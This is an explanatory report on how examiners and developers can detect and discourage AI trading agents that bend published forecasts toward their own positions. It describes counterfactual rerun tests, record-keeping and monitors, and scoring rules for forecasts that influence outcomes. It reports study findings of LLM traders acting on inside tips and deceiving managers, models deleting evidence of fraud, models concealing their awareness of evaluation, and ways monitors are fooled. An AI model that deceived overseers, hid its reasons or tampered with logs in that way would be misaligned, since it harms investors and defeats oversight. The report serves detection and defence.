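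Manipulation is also harder to find when an agent trades on several kinds of market, because CAT covers shares and listed options but not futures or contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. An agent could publish a misleading forecast of Verizon's revenue and make money on a prediction market, while its share trades looked normal. FINRA also points out that CAT doesn't capture share trades made outside the exchanges and brokers that have to report to it.

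Private leaks leave traces in the clients' trades. The audit trail doesn't contain the messages, but an examiner can look for accounts that often buy just before a forecast appears. Suppose an account buys a certain share in 2% of trading hours, and it bought in the hour before 6 of an agent's 20 forecasts. The probability of six or more matches by luck is about two in a million, but a search of a million similar accounts would still turn up about two that match this often, even if nobody leaked anything.

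The hardest case to detect may be an agent at one firm whose forecasts help an agent at another. Each firm's records could look ordinary, and the customer identifier wouldn't connect them. A supervisor could test whether the first agent's errors favour the second agent's positions, but 1,000 agents can be paired as publisher and trader in 999,000 ways. At the usual 5% level, about 25,000 pairs would look suspicious by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, the supervisor would need about 2,500 forecasts from each publisher instead of 500.

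More data wouldn't solve the selection problem. Ross and colleagues found that different language models tend to make similar errors when they value an asset. Two honest agents could therefore overestimate the same share, with one publishing a high forecast while the other buys it. To show that two agents were working together, an investigator would need evidence of a connection, such as common ownership, payments or messages between them.

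## Testing the agent itself and removing the incentive

An examiner with access to an AI agent can restore it to its earlier state, change one fact, such as its financial position, and check whether its published forecast changes. This test can't be run on a human analyst, who can't be made to forget the first forecast.

### Swapping the agent's position

In a swapped-position test, an examiner gives copies of an agent the same evidence but different market positions. To test a forecast about a rate cut, for example, the examiner gives three fresh copies the same packet of news and data. One copy holds 10,000 rate-cut contracts, another holds an equal bet against a cut, and the third holds no position. Each copy writes a forecast for its usual readers, and the examiner intercepts it.

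The examiner assigns the positions at random and runs the copies in random order, so that a change to the model during the test doesn't affect one group more than another. The examiner also separately asks for each copy's private estimate, for example the probability it would use to size a bet that no reader will see.

Suppose the examiner does this with 200 packets. The copy that gains from a rise publishes a forecast 4 percentage points higher, on average, than the copy that gains from a fall, and the standard deviation of the difference is 12 points. The standard error is:

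12 ÷ √200 ≈ 0.85 points

The gap is 4.7 times its standard error, and its 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 5.7 points. If positions made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 200,000 tests.

The copies with no position show where the gap comes from. If the average forecast is 52% from copies holding "yes" contracts, 50% from copies with no position and 48% from copies holding "no" contracts, the agent shifts its forecast two points towards whatever it holds. If it holds 10,000 contracts and readers move the price a quarter of the way to its forecast, it earns $50 per forecast from that shift.

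A bias this small is hard to find from outside. Checking whether the agent's errors favour its positions would take more than 3,000 published forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. Reruns of the agent give the same chance with only 71 pairs, because the examiner compares two forecasts with each other and doesn't have to wait for the noisy outcome.

The average can also hide rare, large lies. An agent that shifted one forecast in ten by 40 points and left the rest alone would produce the same mean of 4 and standard deviation of 12, so the examiner has to read the individual pairs. Rerunning a packet many times is a better way to judge one disputed forecast than relying on an average over 200 others.

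### What a gap proves

If the published forecasts change with the agent's position but its private estimates don't, the agent's reporting depends on what it holds. If both change, the agent may have changed its mind. An agent that learns its fund owns shares in a company could reasonably infer that someone at the fund knows something good about the company, and then the copies wouldn't have the same evidence. The examiner can weaken that inference by telling every copy that a client transferred the holding to the fund for unrelated reasons.

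It is hard to get a reliable private estimate from a model. To measure lying in *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models about a fact while pressuring them to misstate it, then asked about the same fact several times without pressure. If the unpressured answers disagreed, they recorded the model as having no belief. They also avoided pressure prompts that contained new "evidence", because it might change what the model believed.

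An estimate that the agent logged before publishing is much better evidence of what it thought than one it supplies during an investigation. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two models to choose a number secretly and reply only that they had. When he later asked for the number, the answers were spread across all ten options, because nothing in the model's state had fixed a choice. When he put a particular choice in the model's context beforehand, it assigned that choice a probability of about 99.9%.

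An agent can also make bets that don't match its stated forecasts without trying to mislead anyone. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed language models an irrelevant picture and then had them choose between a safe bond and a risky share. Cheerful pictures made them choose the share about 17 percentage points more often than gloomy ones did, but barely changed their stated probability that the share was good. When Zheng asked for the probability right after showing the picture, it changed too.

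An examiner can allow for this by asking one copy of the agent for the public forecast and another for the private estimate, and by adding a placebo position in an unrelated company. If owning shares in a shoe manufacturer also raises the agent's forecast of a rate cut, the agent is probably reacting to talk of holdings and gains in general.

The examiner can also vary what readers know. In a simulated insider trade, Shkolnikov told two models either that their manager already knew about the inside tip or that she didn't. When she didn't know, one model's preference for denying it was 33 points stronger and the other's was 13 points stronger, though the size of the effect depended heavily on the question's wording. If an agent's 4-point gap disappears when readers already have its private estimate, the gap is probably related to influencing them.

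Even that wouldn't prove legal intent. The test can show that the agent's forecasts depend on its position, but not that any person wanted this or knew about it.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave better when it suspects a test. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 model showed significant awareness of being evaluated and didn't always mention it. The company had withheld the full results of one set of tests on an earlier model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model often wrote that it recognised the tests. Anthropic said it didn't trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

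Passing the test is therefore less informative than failing it. The examiner can make the test harder to recognise by replaying real working days, with the agent's usual tools and data, and changing only the account balance. Invented companies and dramatic threats are more likely to reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

The examiner also has to test the version of the agent that published the forecast, because a newer version's training data may include the central bank's decision. If the old version is gone, testing the current one can still show whether its forecasts favour its positions, but gives much weaker evidence about last year's forecast.

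Even the right version of the agent may respond differently to the same input. A survey of LLM trading agents by Ren and colleagues cites a study in which leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time. An examiner should run some pairs with identical positions to measure this ordinary variation before attributing a difference to the position.

### The records a rerun needs

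A rerun is only as good as the records used to restore the agent. Ren and colleagues list ten kinds. For a suspected misleading forecast, these six probably matter most:

| Record | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|
| Inputs, with their sources and arrival times | Whether the evidence supported a 60% forecast at the time |
| Memory | Whether the agent had stored its position, or notes on which forecasts made money |
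| Model version, prompt and settings | Whether the rerun uses the same agent |
| Messages between agents | Whether a trading agent told the forecasting agent what it held |
| Orders and the reasons logged for them | What probability the agent used to size its bets |
| Human approvals and overrides | Who could have stopped the forecast |

None of the studies in the survey recorded enough to reconstruct a single decision, including its inputs, reasoning, orders, model version and human approvals. Researchers most often kept the agent's reasoning, which is the weakest evidence.

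Ren and colleagues rank evidence as an auditor would, with the agent's own explanation last. Above it, in ascending order, are the firm's internal logs, reruns and stress tests, inspection of the model itself, and confirmation from outsiders such as an exchange or broker. Even highly ranked evidence may not be sufficient. For example, a broker's statement can prove that the agent sold 50,000 shares at 10:20, but not why it sold them.

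Logs also lose most of their value if the agent can edit them. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) gave 16 models the job of monitoring staff messages at an invented company. The chief executive then asked them to delete messages containing evidence of fraud and violence. Seven models deleted the messages in all ten runs, and four never did. Although the prompt had told the models to obey the chief executive and protect profits, the result is a good reason to store an agent's logs where neither the agent nor the person directing it can change them.

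Existing rules only partly require this. US brokers must keep electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite, or with an audit trail that can restore the originals. The EU's AI Act requires operators to keep logs from high-risk systems for at least six months, but algorithmic trading isn't on its high-risk list. According to Ren and colleagues, neither rule settles whether a firm must keep an agent's prompts, memory and reasoning.

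### Concealment by LLM traders

In the best-known case of an LLM trader hiding its reasons, a 2023 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 traded on an inside tip and misled its manager. GPT-4 is now several generations out of date, so the experiment is better evidence that concealment can happen than of how often it happens now.

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the scenario with seven freely downloadable models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families. They compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one gathered information, one proposed a strategy, and one traded and reported to the manager. They also varied the kind of pressure and the instructions, which ranged from ethical to ruthless.

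| | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the reason, if it traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept hiding it when questioned, if it had hidden it | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three | 31.0% | 62.2% |

The teams deceived their manager twice as often as single agents did, mainly because they traded on the tip twice as often. After the trade, single agents and teams were almost equally likely to conceal it. Part of the difference may come from the job descriptions. The information agent's role included passing on private market signals, which could have made the tip look like ordinary research.

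The follow-up answers matter most to investigators. Direct questions almost never produced a confession, so interviewing the agent can't replace examining its records.

These seven models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, which generally seem more honest. On MASK, ten prominent models from early 2025 or earlier lied in 27% to 63% of cases. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, gives Claude Mythos Preview a score of 95.4% for honesty under pressure on the same benchmark. But MASK tests only for false statements, so an agent that published a sincere forecast and hid its order to sell could get a perfect score.

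Misconduct has also continued despite good scores. Anthropic says Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's internal activity indicates it is aware these actions are wrong.

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a simulated market whose software blocked forbidden orders. The software rejected 8.9% of the orders from GPT-6 Astra and 11.5% of those from Claude Fable. These were failed orders rather than lies, and some broke limits that the models couldn't fully see. But one older DeepSeek model wrote that a share had risen 15.4%, above the 10% limit for trading, then tried to sell it while claiming that the order complied with every rule.

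### Reading the agent's reasoning and internal activity

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can catch a plan to deceive if the agent writes it down. One of the Llama models in Onyame and colleagues' experiment wrote "I therefore need to formulate a deceptive response" before it told the manager that the trade's timing had been lucky.

Other agents leave less evidence. In a study of pricing agents that Ren and colleagues discuss, the most collusive model openly stated that it meant to cooperate, but its reasoning didn't faithfully reflect how it set prices. The model with the most faithful reasoning still set prices above the competitive level. A monitor that looks for suspicious words could miss harmful behavior if the agent never describes it as harmful.

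Reading the trader's explanation can even make a monitor worse at catching orders that break the rules. Luo and colleagues had four models judge 128 such orders in a simulated market. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 when given only the order, the rules and the account, and 19 when also given the trader's explanation. Telling it to explicitly check the order reduced this to 2. The other three models showed no clear effect, but it still seems sensible for a monitor to judge the trade before reading the trader's reasons.

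The same study tested how well models recognise manipulation in trading records. With neutral account names, Claude Fable found about 75% of the manipulative trades, and about 75% of its alerts were correct. Kimi K3 found 92%, but only 60% of its alerts were correct. Half of the test cases were manipulative, a far higher share than normal. If only 50 of 10,000 episodes were manipulative, Claude Fable would produce about 38 correct alerts and 2,500 false ones at the same error rates.

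A simple statistical classifier did better, scoring 90% on both measures, though it had trained on 900 labelled examples produced by the same software. The models' combined score for precision and detection fell by 8 to 18 points when the researchers removed account names that hinted at the trader's role.

A probe is a small program for reading information from a model's internal activity, such as whether the model treats a statement as false. In principle, it could detect when an agent publishes a forecast of 60% but its internal activity indicates a lower estimate. Ren and colleagues describe a study in which a rival changed how market data was presented to pricing agents. Probes could identify which runs the rival had interfered with, but not which ones had led to harmful prices.

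There seem to be no published error rates for probes that look for misleading forecasts. A developer could measure them by training a probe on some pairs from the swapped-position test and checking it on others. An outside examiner would need the developer's help, because a probe requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies rarely give customers.

### Taking away the reason to mislead

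Testing catches a biased agent after someone has built it. Developers and operators can also reduce the profit from misleading readers:

| Remedy | Part of the incentive it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate forecasting from trading | The forecaster's reward no longer depends on a position | Forecaster and trader can't freely share what they learn |
| Hide positions from the forecaster | It can't tell which way to lean | Another system has to handle disclosure |
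| Score forecasts for accuracy | A lie lowers the forecaster's reward | Scores arrive late and depend partly on luck |
| Timestamp forecasts before trades | The chance to change the record later | Prices may move while the firm waits |
| Disclose positions | Some of the readers' response | Rivals can see what the firm holds |
| Require a holding period | The profit from a brief price jump | Honest traders carry more risk |
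| Penalise misleading conduct in training | The extra reward for a successful lie | The agent may learn to evade the detector |

Separating the forecaster from the trader works only if the trader can't steer what the forecaster writes. In Byrd's social media experiment, the model that wrote the posts had no position and earned no trading reward, but the trading program chose the posts' mood. The owner can also reintroduce the incentive. If a fund tries ten forecasters and keeps the one whose forecasts coincide with the highest trading profits, it may select a biased forecaster, even one that has never seen the fund's positions.

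Even if a fund hides its positions, a forecaster asked about only 20 companies could guess that the fund owns them. The fund could instead ask about all 500 companies in a large share index, but at $8 a question, this would cost $4,000 rather than $160. The fund could also still publish only the forecasts it liked.

Accuracy scoring has a subtler weakness. A common method penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that believes the event has a 42% chance minimises its expected penalty by publishing 42%. Publishing 60% instead raises the expected penalty by 0.0324 (0.18²).

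Suppose the agent holds 10,000 contracts and readers close a quarter of the gap. The lie then earns $450 more than the truth, so a penalty of about $13,900 times the squared error would cancel the gain. But the agent could tell a smaller lie by publishing 51%, which earns $225 more than the truth and adds only about $113 to the expected penalty. Because the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration and the gain only in proportion to it, a small enough exaggeration is always profitable.

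The developer would have to raise the multiplier to $125,000 to reduce the most profitable exaggeration to one percentage point. An honest 42% forecast would then bring a penalty of $42,050 if the event happened and $22,050 if it didn't. Even if these penalties are only points in a training program, they would far outweigh a few hundred dollars of trading profit. Accuracy scoring therefore works best when the forecaster has no competing reward from trading.

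A timestamp mostly makes detection more likely. It is more useful if the firm also logs the agent's private estimate before publication, in a system the agent can't edit. Requiring the agent to publish before it trades doesn't remove the incentive, because an agent with no position could publish a pessimistic forecast and then buy after the price falls.

Disclosure, which the law sometimes requires, lets readers give the forecast less weight. A holding period reduces the profit even if they don't. If an agent must keep a prediction market contract until it pays out, the agent gains nothing from a temporary price rise. Shares have no final payout, so a mistaken price could outlast the holding period, as small distortions on Manifold lasted for months.

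Waiting also exposes honest traders to losses. If a $20 share typically moves 2% a day, the value of 50,000 shares could easily change by $90,000 over 20 trading days, six times what the misleading forecast earned in the earlier example. The rule would also have to cover related positions, because the agent could otherwise keep the shares and offset their risk with options.

A developer could train against the behaviour directly by penalising an agent whenever its forecasts changed with its position, then check the result with a separate test. Byrd used a similar penalty, with a detector that reduced a trader's reward whenever the trader appeared to be spoofing.

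More general honesty training has shown promise. Onyame and colleagues trained their models on examples of admitting dishonesty and disclosing harmful instructions, none of which involved insider trading. The share of runs with sustained deception fell from 31% to 16% for single agents and from 62% to 30% for teams. A second stage, in which a smaller, honesty-trained model guided each model's answers, reduced these figures to 6% and 15%. General ability suffered little, with scores on three tests falling by at most about three percentage points. But a 15% rate of sustained deception is still far too high for an agent that publishes hundreds of forecasts a week.

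### Forecasts that influence the outcome

Accuracy scoring can reward a false forecast even when the forecaster has no position. The usual proof that such scoring rewards honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption back to 1956. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when the forecast can affect the event.

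Their example is a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. Suppose the true probability of such a run is 21% plus 0.3 times the published forecast, because a higher forecast frightens more customers. The honest forecast is 30%, since publishing 30% makes the true probability 21% + 9% = 30%.

The squared-error score instead rewards the AI for understating the risk. An honest forecast of 30% has an expected penalty of 0.210. If the AI publishes 15%, the true probability falls to 25.5% and the expected penalty to 0.201. The published forecast is then more than ten points too low, but it scores better because a calmer public makes the outcome easier to predict.

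For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a developer who knows the maximum strength of this influence can design a score that makes the error as small as desired, but some mistakes must then count far more than others. A forecaster might have millions of dollars at stake when the probability is near two-thirds and only a few cents when it is near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no score can make the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that ordinary accuracy scores fail to deter this manipulation, and proposed a simple class of scores for yes-or-no questions that avoids it.

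A developer can instead train the forecaster to treat the true probability as fixed while it chooses its answer, then update that probability and repeat. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts at 50% would move to 36%, then 31.8%, then 30.5%, and settle at 30%. This training never rewards the forecaster for changing what customers do, so it removes the incentive to influence them.

Sometimes more than one forecast would be honest. In another version of the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected penalty of 0.09, so an accuracy score gives the AI no reason to prefer a safe bank to a failing one. If the AI also had even a small bet against the bank's shares, it would do better by publishing 90%, and its private estimate would also be 90%.
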